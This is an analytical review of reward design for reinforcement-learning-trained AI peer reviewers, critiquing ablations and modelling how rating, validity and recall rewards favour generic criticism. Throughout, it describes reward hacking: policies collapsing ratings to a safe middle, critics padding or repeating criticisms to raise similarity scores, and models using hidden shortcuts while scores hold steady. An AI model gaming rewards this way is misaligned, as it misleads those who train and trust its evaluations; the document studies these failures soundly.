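The classifiers are only moderately accurate. Their weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each label according to how common the label is, was 0.69 for figures and 0.66 for novelty. They also learned from labels produced by a language model rather than a human expert. That model had to label each sentence as either "drawn from" the supplied text or in conflict with it. It had no option for sentences that the text neither supports nor contradicts, which would include many of a reviewer's own observations.

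REM-CTX had the highest total aspect coverage of the seven systems that Taechoyotin and Acuna compared on 234 papers. But its final reviews scored lower on novelty correspondence than those of Qwen3-8B before training. Taechoyotin and Acuna found that the untrained model mostly summarised the paper and repeated the supplied information. When they included REM-CTX's written reasoning in the evaluation, its correspondence scores matched or exceeded Qwen3-8B's. They conclude that REM-CTX uses the information in its reasoning and then writes a more critical review. Their explanation is plausible, but it implies that a high correspondence score does not indicate a good review.

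### Did the correspondence rewards work?

In an ablation, Taechoyotin and Acuna compared the full system with versions that lacked one or both correspondence rewards.

| Version | Figure correspondence | Novelty correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Figure reward only | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Novelty reward only | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.58 |

They write that each reward achieves its aim and that novelty correspondence is highest when training includes the novelty reward. Their results contradict this, since novelty correspondence is highest, at 0.58, in the version with neither reward, and adding the novelty reward alone lowers it to 0.52. The evidence for the figure reward is slightly better, but the novelty reward alone raises figure correspondence more than the figure reward alone does. On average, versions with the figure reward score 0.02 higher on figure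 correspondence than versions without it, while versions with the novelty reward score 0.01 lower on novelty correspondence than versions without it. Differences this small could easily be noise.

It is also unclear what the experiment changed, because Taechoyotin and Acuna contradict themselves. They first say that they trained the four versions under identical conditions for seven epochs (passes through the training data), then say that the ablation only removes the extra information from the input and involves no retraining. If the second description is right, the results measure the effect of the information and not of the rewards.

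### Why criticism fell during training

Criticism was the only score that fell during REM-CTX's training. It was also negatively correlated with most of the other scores, including praise, importance, results and novelty correspondence. Taechoyotin and Acuna standardised the scores before plotting them, so the plot shows the direction of the change but not its size. The correlations add less evidence than they seem to, because they compare scores over the course of training, and a falling score tends to correlate negatively with any rising one.

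GRPO can produce this kind of fall even when criticism earns a positive reward. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show mathematically how closely the advantage follows each part of a summed reward. For a part with standard deviation s, in a total reward with standard deviation S, the correlation with the advantage is

> (s² + C) ÷ (s × S)

where C is the sum of that part's covariances with all the other parts. If C is negative and larger in size than s², the correlation is negative, and training tends to push that part down.

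Suppose that, among the sampled reviews of one paper, the standard deviation is 0.05 for the share of critical sentences and 0.2 for the total reward. Suppose the more critical reviews also contain less praise and fewer remarks on importance, so that C is −0.004. The correlation between the two is then (0.0025 − 0.004) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2), or −0.15. More critical reviews would tend to have lower advantages, even though every critical sentence is rewarded.

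Nobody has shown that this happened in REM-CTX. Showing it would require the covariances within each group of sampled reviews. The fall is not inevitable with these nine scores, because the criticism score rose from 0.231 to 0.310 when REMOR-U was trained with reinforcement learning. In REMOR-H, where criticism had almost no weight, the criticism score fell to 0.169, below the human average.

Ichihara and colleagues propose standardising each part of the reward before adding the parts together, so that parts with large variances don't dominate. This might not protect criticism. By their formula for the modified method, a part still correlates negatively with the advantage if its correlations with the other parts add up to less than −1. REM-CTX has eleven other parts, so an average correlation of −0.1 would be enough.

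Taechoyotin and Acuna suggest grouping the scores, but leave this to future work. In the invented example, averaging the eleven other parts into a single score would shrink C from −0.004 to about −0.0004. Criticism would then correlate positively with the advantage, and training would favour reviews with more criticism. The classifiers would still give a critical sentence full credit even if the criticism was wrong.

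## Rewards for matching human ratings and for winning comparisons, August 2025

ReviewRL, which Zeng and colleagues published three months after REMOR, uses a reward with two parts. The policy earns one part for rating a paper as human reviewers did, and the other when a judge model prefers its review to a reference review of the same paper. REMOR's reward neither considers the rating a reviewer gives nor compares one review with another.

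Zeng and colleagues write that rewarding a policy only for matching human ratings is not enough, because its reviews become overly generic. That would link generic text to one particular reward, but their figures support a weaker conclusion.

### How ReviewRL computes its reward

For each training paper, Zeng and colleagues convert the human ratings to a scale from 1 to 10 and average them. If s is this average and ŝ is the policy's rating, then

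> Rating reward = exp(−(s − ŝ)² ÷ 2σ²)

The reward follows a bell curve. An exact match earns 1, and the reward falls towards 0 as the error grows, more slowly when the width σ is larger.

A format penalty takes off a point for each required part that is missing from the output: the written reasoning, the summary, the strengths and the weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues weight the two components, add them, and clip the sum, which means replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1:

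> Rule-based reward = clip(α × rating reward − β × number of missing parts, 0, 1)

The penalty depends only on whether a part is present, so a list of weaknesses that would suit any paper satisfies it.

The judge is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters. It receives the paper's abstract or text and two reviews, and picks the better review. The policy's review gets a reward of 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The judge's instructions list six criteria: accuracy, completeness, detail, comparison with existing work, constructiveness and clarity. Under detail, the instructions call for "specific examples and detailed comments rather than vague statements". Specificity can therefore help a review win, but the judge gives a single verdict on the whole review, so a vague review can still win on the other criteria.

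The reference review is usually machine-written. For some papers it is a language model's condensed version of several human reviews, and for others it is the meta-review from DeepReview's dataset. The judge's instructions also forbid ties, so when the two reviews are equally good, chance or some superficial preference decides whether the reward is 1 or 0.

The final reward is the plain average of the rule-based reward and the judge's verdict. If the human ratings of the invented compression paper average 5.5 and σ, α and β are all 1, a generic review that rates the paper 6 and loses to the reference gets 0.44. A precise review that rates it 3 and wins gets 0.52, only slightly more. The generic review would get 0.94 if it happened to win.

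### The training run

The policy is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning on part of DeepReview's data. Its input includes the paper and the results of an arXiv search. Reinforcement learning ran for only 15 optimisation steps over 48 hours, with eight reviews sampled per paper.

Zeng and colleagues used Reinforce++ instead of GRPO. In its basic form, Reinforce++ compares each review with every review in the batch, not only with those of the same paper (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *REINFORCE++*). Suppose a batch contains two papers with human averages of 5.5 and 8, and the policy rates both of them 6 every time. With GRPO, the rating reward would produce no update, because all the reviews of a given paper get the same reward. With Reinforce++, every review of the first paper would become more likely and every review of the second less likely, regardless of its text. These updates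 cancel out on average over many samples, but they add noise.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a small group can magnify tiny differences in reward, and Reinforce++ avoids this. Hu and colleagues compared Reinforce++ with GRPO on general chat tasks. GRPO's reward rose quickly while the policy moved far from its starting point, which they read as a sign of reward hacking.

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm seems to have mattered little for ReviewRL. Zeng and colleagues repeated the training with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm. The mean squared error of the ratings was 2.59 with Reinforce++, 2.63 with GRPO and 2.69 with PPO.

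### What a safe rating earns

Zeng and colleagues do not state the width σ. If it is 1, a policy that rates every paper 5.5 earns the following:

| Average human rating | Error | Rating reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 4.5 or 6.5 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 or 7 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 3.5 or 7.5 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 3 or 8 | 2.5 | 0.04 |

Most papers are near the top of this table. According to the counts in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026), 62% of ICLR 2024 reviews gave a 5 or a 6, and averages over several reviewers lie closer to the middle than single ratings do. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) estimates how much ICLR 2025 reviewers of the same paper agree. Combined with that year's scores, this estimate implies that papers' average ratings have a mean of about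 5.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.2. If the averages follow a bell curve, a policy that always answers 5.5 earns a rating reward of about 0.63.

Even a perfect reviewer would earn less than 1, because an average of about four human ratings is partly luck. Under the same assumptions, a policy that always gave the average rating of an unlimited number of reviewers would earn about 0.82. The constant answer earns 77% of that without any information about the paper. This share depends on the unknown width σ, and ranges from about 64% when σ is 0.5 to 90% when σ is 2.

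Errors that barely reduce the policy's reward can matter a great deal to a paper's authors. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) notes that ICLR ratings cluster around the acceptance threshold, and estimates that about 30% of ICLR 2026 decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer moved their rating by one level. Such a move shifts a paper's average rating by about half a point, and an error of that size lowers the policy's reward by only 0.12.

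In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) left ratings out of the data for their trained reviewer, arguing that the available ratings usually come from after the rebuttal and may no longer match the criticisms in the original review. Rewarding a policy for matching ratings that change unpredictably adds to the incentive to stay near the middle.

### Why the ratings collapsed to 6

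The shape of the rating reward may explain why ratings collapsed to around 6 when Zeng and colleagues skipped the supervised fine-tuning.

Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct badly overrates papers. Its squared error on Zeng and colleagues' test papers was 12.0, or a typical error of about 3.5 points. Suppose that it rates the compression paper 8 in seven samples and 6 in the eighth. With σ at 1, the 8s each get a reward of 0.04 and the 6 gets 0.88, so training strongly favours the 6. Training also favours a 6 on a weaker paper with an average of 4, where an 8 gets practically nothing and a 6 gets 0.14. An 8 gets a higher reward than a 6 only when the paper's average is above 7. The policy can therefore learn to rate papers 6 long before it learns to tell good papers from bad ones. After that, a rating of 3 for a weak paper would get a higher reward, but the policy rarely produces one,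 so training has few chances to reinforce it.

Zeng and colleagues tried to prevent this by rebalancing the training papers. They removed some papers with averages between 5 and 6 and repeated some with very high or very low averages. If they had spread the averages evenly between 1 and 10, always answering 5.5 would have earned only 0.28 on average, again with σ at 1. Rebalancing alone helped somewhat, but the policy's ratings still didn't spread out enough. They covered the whole scale only when rebalancing was combined with supervised fine-tuning. This fits the explanation above, because a policy fine-tuned on human ratings gives some low and high ratings, which can then be rewarded.

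Rebalancing may lead the policy to give too many very high and very low ratings at a real conference, because it was trained on an artificially large share of very good and very bad papers. The evaluation would not reveal this, since Zeng and colleagues also balanced their test set roughly evenly across ratings.

### How much the ratings improved

On 472 papers from ICLR 2025, reinforcement learning lowered the squared error from 2.83 to 2.59, so the typical error (its square root) fell from 1.68 points to 1.61. The rank correlation with the human averages rose much more, from 0.335 to 0.634. A rank correlation of 1 means the model puts the papers in the same order as the humans, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The same training method lowered the squared error of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 3.01 to 2.80.

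A constant guess provides a baseline for judging these errors. The lowest squared error it can achieve is the variance of the human averages. Huang and Zhou built a set of ICLR 2025 papers with similarly spread-out ratings (standard deviation 2.16), on which the best constant guess would have a squared error of about 4.7. ReviewRL looks very good against that baseline.

But the ratings in Zeng and colleagues' test set probably vary less. If a model's ratings have a correlation of r with the human averages, their squared error can't be lower than the variance of those averages times (1 − r²). The supervised model had an error of 2.83 and a rank correlation of 0.335. Unless its ordinary correlation was very different from its rank correlation, the variance was at most 2.83 ÷ (1 − 0.335²), or about 3.2. A reviewer that gave every test paper the mean human rating would have had an error equal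 to that variance, so the supervised model did only slightly better, if at all. CycleReviewer (4.41), a 7-billion-parameter DeepReviewer (3.45) and every general-purpose model in the comparison (4.85 to 12.02) did worse than that reviewer would have.

Reinforcement learning therefore mainly improved the policy's ability to tell papers apart. Zeng and colleagues also counted how often a model's ratings of two papers differed by at least as much as the average human ratings did. This share rose from 26% to 36%, which suggests that the policy began to use more of the scale. More extreme ratings improve the ordering when they are right, but the wrong ones add large errors, which may be why the squared error fell so little. On one measure of ordering, ReviewRL did worse than DeepReviewer, putting 58% of pairs in the same order as the human reviewers, compared with 64%.

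### Does a rating reward make reviews generic?

To find out what the judge contributed, Zeng and colleagues trained a version of ReviewRL with only the rule-based reward. They then had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, another language model, score the reviews from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

| Quality | Supervised model | With the rule-based reward only | With the judge reward as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic coverage | 4.07 | 4.05 | 4.36 |
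| Similarity to a plausible human review | 4.01 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Correctness of claims | 4.18 | 4.17 | 4.52 |
| Absence of invented content | 4.15 | 4.18 | 4.62 |
| Analytical depth | 3.99 | 3.96 | 4.18 |
| Actionable insights | 3.97 | 3.90 | 4.12 |
| Adherence to guidelines | 4.08 | 4.06 | 4.37 |

In describing their method, Zeng and colleagues write that relying solely on the rating reward leads to overly generic reviews that lack analytical depth and actionable insights. The first two columns, which are the relevant comparison, are almost identical. The score for analytical depth fell by 0.03 and the score for actionable insights fell by 0.07, the largest difference of the seven. The score for absence of invented content rose slightly.

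Zeng and colleagues give no margins of error. If the scores for single papers had a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two averages over 472 papers would have a standard error of about 0.03. The fall in actionable insights would then be borderline significant, and with seven comparisons, one difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Six of the seven scores fell, but because the scores tend to rise and fall together, this is weaker evidence than six independent falls would be.

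None of the seven scores measures whether a criticism would fit other papers. The actionable insights score comes closest because its definition includes specific suggestions, but a clear instruction can still be generic. The reviews could have become more generic without any of these scores changing much.

The table does support a more modest claim, which Zeng and colleagues also make, that reinforcement learning without the judge reward did not significantly improve the text. This is expected, because the rating reward depends on a single number and the format penalty on whether a few sections are present. The table is only weak evidence that the rating reward made the text worse. The run also lasted only 15 steps from a supervised start, so the reviews may have had little time to change, and a longer run with the same reward might have given a different result.

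The supervised model's reviews may already have been generic. If so, a rating reward that does not change the text would preserve the problem without having caused it.

### What the judge reward added

Adding the judge's verdict raised all seven scores above those of the supervised model, by between 0.15 and 0.47. These differences are far too large to be sampling noise. The scores for avoiding invented content and making correct claims rose most. Those for actionable insights and similarity to a plausible human review rose least, and the score for analytical depth rose by 0.19.

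It is harder to say how much better the reviews really were. The policy trained to win the approval of one language model, and another language model then graded it on similar criteria. The two models come from different developers, which makes it less likely that the policy merely exploited a quirk of the first one. But language models can share biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

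> Judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term includes, for example, a preference for longer answers. Training raises the total, which the policy can do by raising either the quality or the bias. If the second judge has the same bias, its scores will rise in both cases. Su and colleagues object to judge rewards on related grounds, arguing that verdicts on something as subjective as a review often vary with the model and instructions used, and that policies may learn to imitate a style at the expense of accuracy.

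ReviewRL's outputs got longer early in training, then levelled off after about step 10. The plot in Zeng and colleagues' published version suggests an increase of no more than about 15%, and the length includes the written reasoning as well as the review. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the higher scores. The average training reward rose from about 0.35 to about 0.50, but this figure combines both halves of the reward, so it does not show how often the policy learned to beat the reference. An average of 0.50 could mean a rule-based reward of 0.7 and wins in 30% of comparisons, or a rule-based reward of 0.3 and wins in 70%.

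*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) later trained a 4-billion-parameter model as a baseline for its own method, using a win-or-lose reward modelled on ReviewRL's but with stricter instructions for the judge. The judge was instructed to penalise generic criticism, repetition and false premises, and not to favour longer or more polished reviews. It could also declare a tie, worth 0.5. The trained model wrote about five review points per paper, slightly fewer than the supervised model it started from.

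Ryu and colleagues then measured what share of each model's review points were correct and raised a serious concern, and what share of the known good points they covered. No model trained with earlier methods, including this one, scored above 23.7 out of 100 on F1, which combines the two shares. A model of the same size that they rewarded for the quality and coverage of its individual criticisms scored 45.1. The comparison favours that model, because its reward estimated the same F1 score. Still, the low baseline scores suggest that telling a judge to penalise generic criticism has limited effect when the policy receives only one verdict for the whole review. A review with one excellent point and four stock complaints can still win, and the update then reinforces all five.

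## Why criticisms that fit any paper can earn more reward

Stock complaints may also earn reward in their own right, even if the developers who designed the reward wanted nothing of the kind. The argument for this has three steps:

1. A reviewer that understands a paper poorly is right more often with a broad criticism than with a precise one.
2. If the reward depends on whether a criticism is valid, or on whether a certain kind of comment is present, but not on how specific the criticism is, then broad criticisms are the safer way to earn it.
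3. A broad criticism can earn reward on most training papers, so training reinforces it again and again. An insight about one paper can earn reward only on that paper.

Steps 1 and 2 are deductions from probability and from how developers compute rewards. Step 3 is partly a deduction and partly an observation, but the observations come from toy models and arithmetic questions, not peer reviews.

### Why broad criticisms are safer

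"The experimental evaluation is limited" describes the same flaw as the precise comment on the invented compression paper. If the precise comment is correct, the broad one is too. But a reviewer who is right that the experiments are limited can still get the precise comment wrong by misreading the abstract or getting a number wrong. The broad comment is therefore at least as likely to be correct, whoever writes it.

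Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time when it calls a paper's experiments limited. To make a more precise version of this criticism, it must also understand what the abstract claims (which it does correctly 90% of the time), find the right model sizes (85%) and read the accuracy losses correctly (75%). If these errors are independent, the precise criticism is right 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75, or about 40%, of the time. If the reviewer were a better reader and did each of the three extra tasks correctly 98% of the time, the precise criticism would be right about 66% of the time.

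This deduction applies only to two versions of the same criticism. When the criticisms differ, a precise one can be easier to get right than a broad one. Even a weak reviewer may notice that a symbol in Equation 4 has no definition, but judging whether a contribution is incremental takes some knowledge of the field.

The evaluations of REMOR, REM-CTX and ReviewRL don't show how often the order reverses in practice, because none of them compares the accuracy of generic and specific criticisms. In the user study in *MARG*, the system's comments were specific but often inaccurate, which is at least consistent with step 1.

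### What different rewards make of the same two reviews

Suppose a policy writes one criticism per review, and a perfect checker awards 1 if the criticism is valid and 0 if it isn't. With the percentages above, broad criticisms earn 0.70 on average and precise ones 0.40. If half of the sampled reviews are of each kind, GRPO gives the broad ones an average advantage of about +0.30 and the precise ones about −0.30, so the policy learns to leave out detail even with a perfect checker.

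REMOR's aspect coverage reward does not measure whether criticisms are valid, so getting the details right earns no reward from it. Step 2 does not apply to ReviewRL's rating reward, which does not depend on the review's text.

The result can change when the reward also depends on how many of a paper's flaws the reviewer finds. Suppose experts have listed ten flaws in the compression paper, and two reviewers each make ten points about it. One makes generic points, which are valid 70% of the time, and the other makes specific points, which are valid 40% of the time.

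| | Generic review | Specific review |
|---|---|---|
| Valid points, out of 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Known flaws covered, out of 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

The generic review's seven valid points cover only one known flaw because several are versions of the same complaint about the experiments, and the rest are too minor for the experts' list. The generic review earns a much higher reward if the reward is based on precision. The specific review scores higher on F1, because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts and the generic review's recall is very low. The specific review still scores higher, 0.38 to 0.32, on a variant of F1 that treats precision as twice as important as recall.

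It is much more sensitive to how the developers match points to flaws. The experts' list might include the untested model size, the lack of a second language and the missing comparison with a recent method. Under a lenient matching procedure, "the experimental evaluation is limited" could count as a match for all three. The generic review would then cover three flaws, and its F1 would rise to 0.42, so it would win on F1 as well. The two reviews would tie if the generic one covered about 23% of the flaws. Fichtl and colleagues' rule, under which one broad concern can match several narrower ones, is reasonable for measuring how much two human reviews overlap, but using it to compute the reward would give the policy more reward for staying broad.

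### When a habit pays on every paper

Training covers thousands of papers, and how a reviewing habit spreads across them depends on more than the reward it earns on each one.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how common any trait of a model's outputs becomes. For a trait that depends only on the text, such as whether a review contains a certain phrase,

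> Change in the trait's average level = covariance between the trait and w

where w is the factor by which a training step multiplies an output's probability. Biologists know the general form as the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next.

If 30% of reviews contain a stock phrase, and a training step makes those reviews 5% more likely on average, the phrase's frequency rises to 31.5%. This happens even if the phrase earned none of the reward, as long as it appears more often in the reviews that training reinforces, which is why Soubki and colleagues call the effect trait hitchhiking. Likewise, a phrase that tends to appear in poor reviews becomes rarer.

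Soubki and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles the reviewing problem. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt mentioned an answer somebody had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half of the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Copying the suggestion is a bit like writing a stock criticism, because it can be used on any question, takes no arithmetic, and earns reward often enough. A model that could do the sums reliably would have earned more reward by ignoring the suggestions, so the result is mainly evidence about weak models.

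Under the Price equation, widely applicable habits have an advantage only if the effect of training on one paper carries over to others. Suppose a stock criticism appears in 5% of a policy's reviews and is valid for 700 of 1,000 training papers. Training multiplies the criticism's odds by 1.01 for each paper where it is valid and divides them by 1.01 for each paper where it is not. If every update carries over fully to all other papers, the criticism ends up in about 74% of reviews. An insight that applies to only one paper and also starts at 5% gets a single update and reaches 5.05%. If nothing carried over, the stock criticism's frequency would barely change either, because each paper would have its own odds, which would be updated only once.

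In practice, updates vary in size and never carry over completely from one paper to another, but a stock sentence is a good candidate for carrying over because the same words fit each paper. The updates also stop once every sampled review of a paper contains the sentence, since GRPO then has no review without it for comparison. By that point, the policy would already be writing the sentence in nearly every review.

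Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) treats the question more generally. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work across them. The researchers focus on misaligned traits, and a leading example of a strategy that works across tasks is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what will score well and does that.

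The post *Physics of RL* describes a similar effect in a mathematical toy model, where reward-seeking that is rare at first can still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. Stock criticisms start with an advantage, because a policy that has learned to imitate human reviews already writes them often. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses another toy model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics. The term also fits stock criticisms, because training has more chances to reinforce sentences that the policy samples often.

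These results do not imply that reviewers will become generic. Papers in one field are less varied than the environments in such models. More importantly, the useful alternative to a stock phrase is a method, not a memorised criticism of one training paper. For example, a reviewer can compare the scope of the abstract's claims with the scope of the experiments. That method also works on thousands of papers, and it produces a different, specific criticism each time.

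Varied training should favour both a stock phrase, such as "more datasets would strengthen the paper", and a general method, such as comparing claims with experiments, over anything tied to a single paper. Which of the two the policy adopts depends on how often each earns reward and how easy it is to learn. As a reader commented on *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking is the easiest path "if it transfers better than the local skills are learnable". A 7-billion-parameter policy can write the stock phrase from the start of training. Comparing claims with experiments across a long paper is much harder, and most early attempts will fail under a validity reward.

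### Exploits in related training

Developers have seen policies exploit rewards for criticism, though the clearest reports involve models that criticise chatbot answers, not papers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained critics that compare two answers to the same question, write a critique and name the better answer. The usual reward depends only on whether the critic names the better answer. With only two options, it can often do so for bad reasons. One 7-billion-parameter critic gave a flawed critique with 44% of its correct verdicts, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro did so with 26%. Some of these critiques were false, and others were true but focused on trivial points.

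Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for making the same criticisms as a human. To choose a measure of similarity, they tested several on 49 critiques they had labelled correct or incorrect. The most accurate was recall, the share of the human's criticisms that the critic also made, which agreed with their labels on 46 of the 49 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the matching. But when they used recall as a reward, the critic learned to produce too many criticisms, and the reward rose while performance on benchmarks fell. A measure that works well on ordinary critiques can fail once a policy is trained to maximize it.

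The compression paper shows why recall has this effect. When recall is the reward, an extra criticism can never lower it. If the specific reviewer made 40 points instead of ten, and eight of them were valid and covered six of the ten known flaws, recall would double from 0.30 to 0.60. Precision would fall to 0.20, and F1 would fall slightly, from 0.34 to 0.30. Stock criticisms are an easy way to lengthen the list, since the policy can add the same ones to every review. Wang and colleagues report that the criticisms multiplied, but not that the extra ones were generic.

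Wang and colleagues switched to F1, calculated only on the main arguments in each critique, but with longer training the critic began to exploit the reward in a different way, by repeating identical criticisms. Its outputs became very long, and its reward for similarity kept rising while its verdicts got worse. Repetition can raise F1 if the matching procedure counts every copy. If the specific reviewer repeated one valid point five more times, nine of its 15 points would count as valid, and its F1 would rise from 0.34 to 0.40 without any new ideas. In response, they instructed the matching model to check for repeated arguments first.

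Their comparison of the finished critics is the closest evidence here on generic text. On a set of test questions, the critic rewarded only for its verdicts used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, while the one also rewarded for matching human criticisms used 4,436. These counts are a rough measure because they grow with the amount of text. The choice of words is more informative. The verdict-only critic relied more on general terms of approval such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful". It also used "specific" and "detailed" more often, so counting such words is a poor way to measure how specific a review is.

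*Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) describes a related problem. Its models read a piece of scientific writing, such as a review or a related-work section, and a list of criteria, then write out their reasoning and give a score. The basic reward is 1.5 for a correct score, 0.5 for a permitted but incorrect score, and −0.5 for an output with no marked score. It does not depend on the content of the reasoning. In early experiments, Şahinuç and colleagues saw signs that models might exploit this by writing only about the scoring criteria. Such reasoning would fit any piece of writing judged by the same criteria, much as a generic review fits any paper.

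An evaluator that ignored the text and guessed the right score 40% of the time would earn an average reward of 0.90 out of a possible 1.5. Şahinuç and colleagues penalized very short and very long outputs, partly to stop evaluators from earning reward this way and partly because some outputs never ended. But an output of moderate length that only restates the criteria would still avoid the penalty.

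Researchers have found similar behaviour in models trained on tasks unrelated to reviewing. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models that learned to copy text to score better on automatic metrics. In some of its test environments, a model's normal performance score held steady or improved while the model used a hidden shortcut more often, so the score would not have revealed the problem.

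### What narrows the gap

A developer can reward specific points more than generic ones. If a valid generic point earns 1 and a valid specific point earns v, specific points match generic ones in the example when 0.40 × v = 0.70, so v must be at least 1.75 for them to keep up. This requires a measure of specificity that the policy can't satisfy by adding a section number or a component's name to a stock sentence.

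Strict matching gives little or no reward for "the experiments are limited", because a point counts only when it identifies the same problem in the same part of the paper as a known flaw. PaperCritic's F1-based reward follows this general approach. Wang and colleagues' test with the 49 critiques also supports comparing critiques with human ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 36 of them correctly when it assessed directly whether each critique was correct, and 45 when it calculated F1 on the main arguments. However, a strict matcher gives no credit for a real flaw that the experts missed.

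Another option is to adapt the difference that Gao and colleagues used to measure how generic a review was. The reward for each point could be its score against the paper under review minus its score against another paper chosen at random. A stock criticism that is valid for 70% of papers would earn 0.70 − 0.70 = 0 on average. A specific point that is valid 40% of the time and almost never fits another paper would earn about 0.40. But this would also discourage reviewers from mentioning serious faults that are common, such as missing significance tests.

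Penalties for repetition solve a narrower problem. Wang and colleagues' check catches a critic that makes the same point ten times in one critique. A check of this kind would miss a reviewer that asks for more datasets once in every review. A developer would have to compare reviews of different papers to catch that.

Penalties for false criticisms can increase the advantage of generic points. If each false point lowers the reward by 1, a generic point earns 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 on average, and a specific one earns 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. The gap doubles from 0.30 to 0.60, and the policy would earn more by making no specific points at all.

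The result is different if the policy can partly predict which of its specific points are invalid. Suppose half of them are valid 75% of the time and the other half only 5%, which still averages 40%. The better half earns an average of 0.50 per point, more than the generic points, and the worse half earns −0.90. The penalty then favors dropping the worse half and keeping the rest. Whether a penalty for false claims encourages or discourages specific criticism therefore depends on how well the reviewer can judge its own claims.

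Step 1 holds less well for stronger models, so the argument is much weaker for a policy that can already verify its own criticisms when training starts. A reviewer that reads the abstract and the tables correctly loses almost no reward by including the details, and it can check whether a stock criticism applies before making it. The percentages in the example suit a weak reader, and the models behind REMOR and ReviewRL had only 7 billion parameters.

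But greater ability does not give that policy an incentive to be specific. If the policy can determine with certainty that the compression paper's experiments are too limited, then "the evaluation is limited" and the comment about an 8-billion-parameter run are both valid, and a validity reward scores them equally. Which one the policy writes then depends on its existing tendencies or on whatever else the reward favours.

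A better reward also cannot help a weak policy that never writes a precise criticism. In Soubki and colleagues' toy model, a trait could not increase if none of the possible outputs had it, however closely the trait was tied to reward.

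## How scores and review text come apart

A policy can earn ReviewRL's rating reward with almost any text, because that reward depends only on the numerical rating and not, like a reward for valid criticisms, on the content of the review.

### Two reviews with a rating of 5

Suppose the human ratings of the invented compression paper average 5.5, and the policy samples these two reviews:

> The paper addresses a timely problem and is easy to follow. However, the novelty is limited and the experiments could be more extensive. Rating: 5

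> The abstract promises a method for models of any size, but the loss in accuracy grows from 1 point at 1 billion parameters to 4 points at 3 billion. If it keeps growing, the method won't work for the large models that most need compressing. A run at 8 billion would settle this and could change my rating. Rating: 5

With σ at 1, both reviews earn a rating reward of 0.88, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. A review that praised the paper from start to finish and then rated it 5 would also earn 0.88. For any one paper,

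> Expected reward = sum over all ratings k of P(k) × reward for k

where P(k) is the probability that the policy gives the rating k. The text affects the reward only if it changes these probabilities. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, show the same for judge models that write an explanation and then pick the better of two answers. Two judges that are equally likely to pick the right answer earn the same reward, however different their explanations.

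A rating reward could still improve the text if the policy wrote its analysis first and worked out the rating from it. Better analysis would then lead to better ratings, so training would reinforce it. But the policy can base its rating on cues it never writes down, such as the topic or how polished the abstract is. Kang and colleagues' acceptance classifiers showed that such cues carry some information.

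Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, found signs of this in models with no special training. They had two versions of ChatGPT and one of Gemini score 58 articles from a university department. The scores correlated moderately with the department's own ratings. The correlation was about as strong when the models were given only the title and abstract as when they were given the full text, so the researchers call the scores guesses. However, 58 articles are too few to rule out that the full text helps somewhat.

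Given only the abstract of one study, ChatGPT commented that the study needed to describe its sample and data coding in more detail, although the full article described both. An author would take this comment as a judgement of the methods section, which ChatGPT had not seen.

A rating reward can also change the review text through trait hitchhiking. If phrases like "solid but incremental" tend to appear with ratings of 5 and 6, they become more common as training pushes ratings towards the middle.

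### Judges rewarded only for their verdicts

The best measurements of how rewarding only the final judgment affects the text come from judge models. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train judges that list their reasons and then choose between two chatbot answers. They rewarded one version only for choosing the answer human experts preferred. For the other, they multiplied this reward by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the experts', so a correct choice with poorly matching reasons earned little.

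During training, the version with the verdict-only reward and the version with the combined reward earned nearly the same reward for their choices, but they differed in how many of the experts' reasons they gave. Before training, the judge gave about 25% of those reasons. That share fell to 21% with the verdict-only reward and rose to 37% with the combined one. Vague reasons received no credit, and one broad reason could not match several of the experts' reasons.

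The verdict-only judge pointed to specific evidence less often and wrote more statements such as "the code has a logical error" without saying where. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, this share fell to almost zero. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the verdict-only judge often picks a winner first and then praises it.

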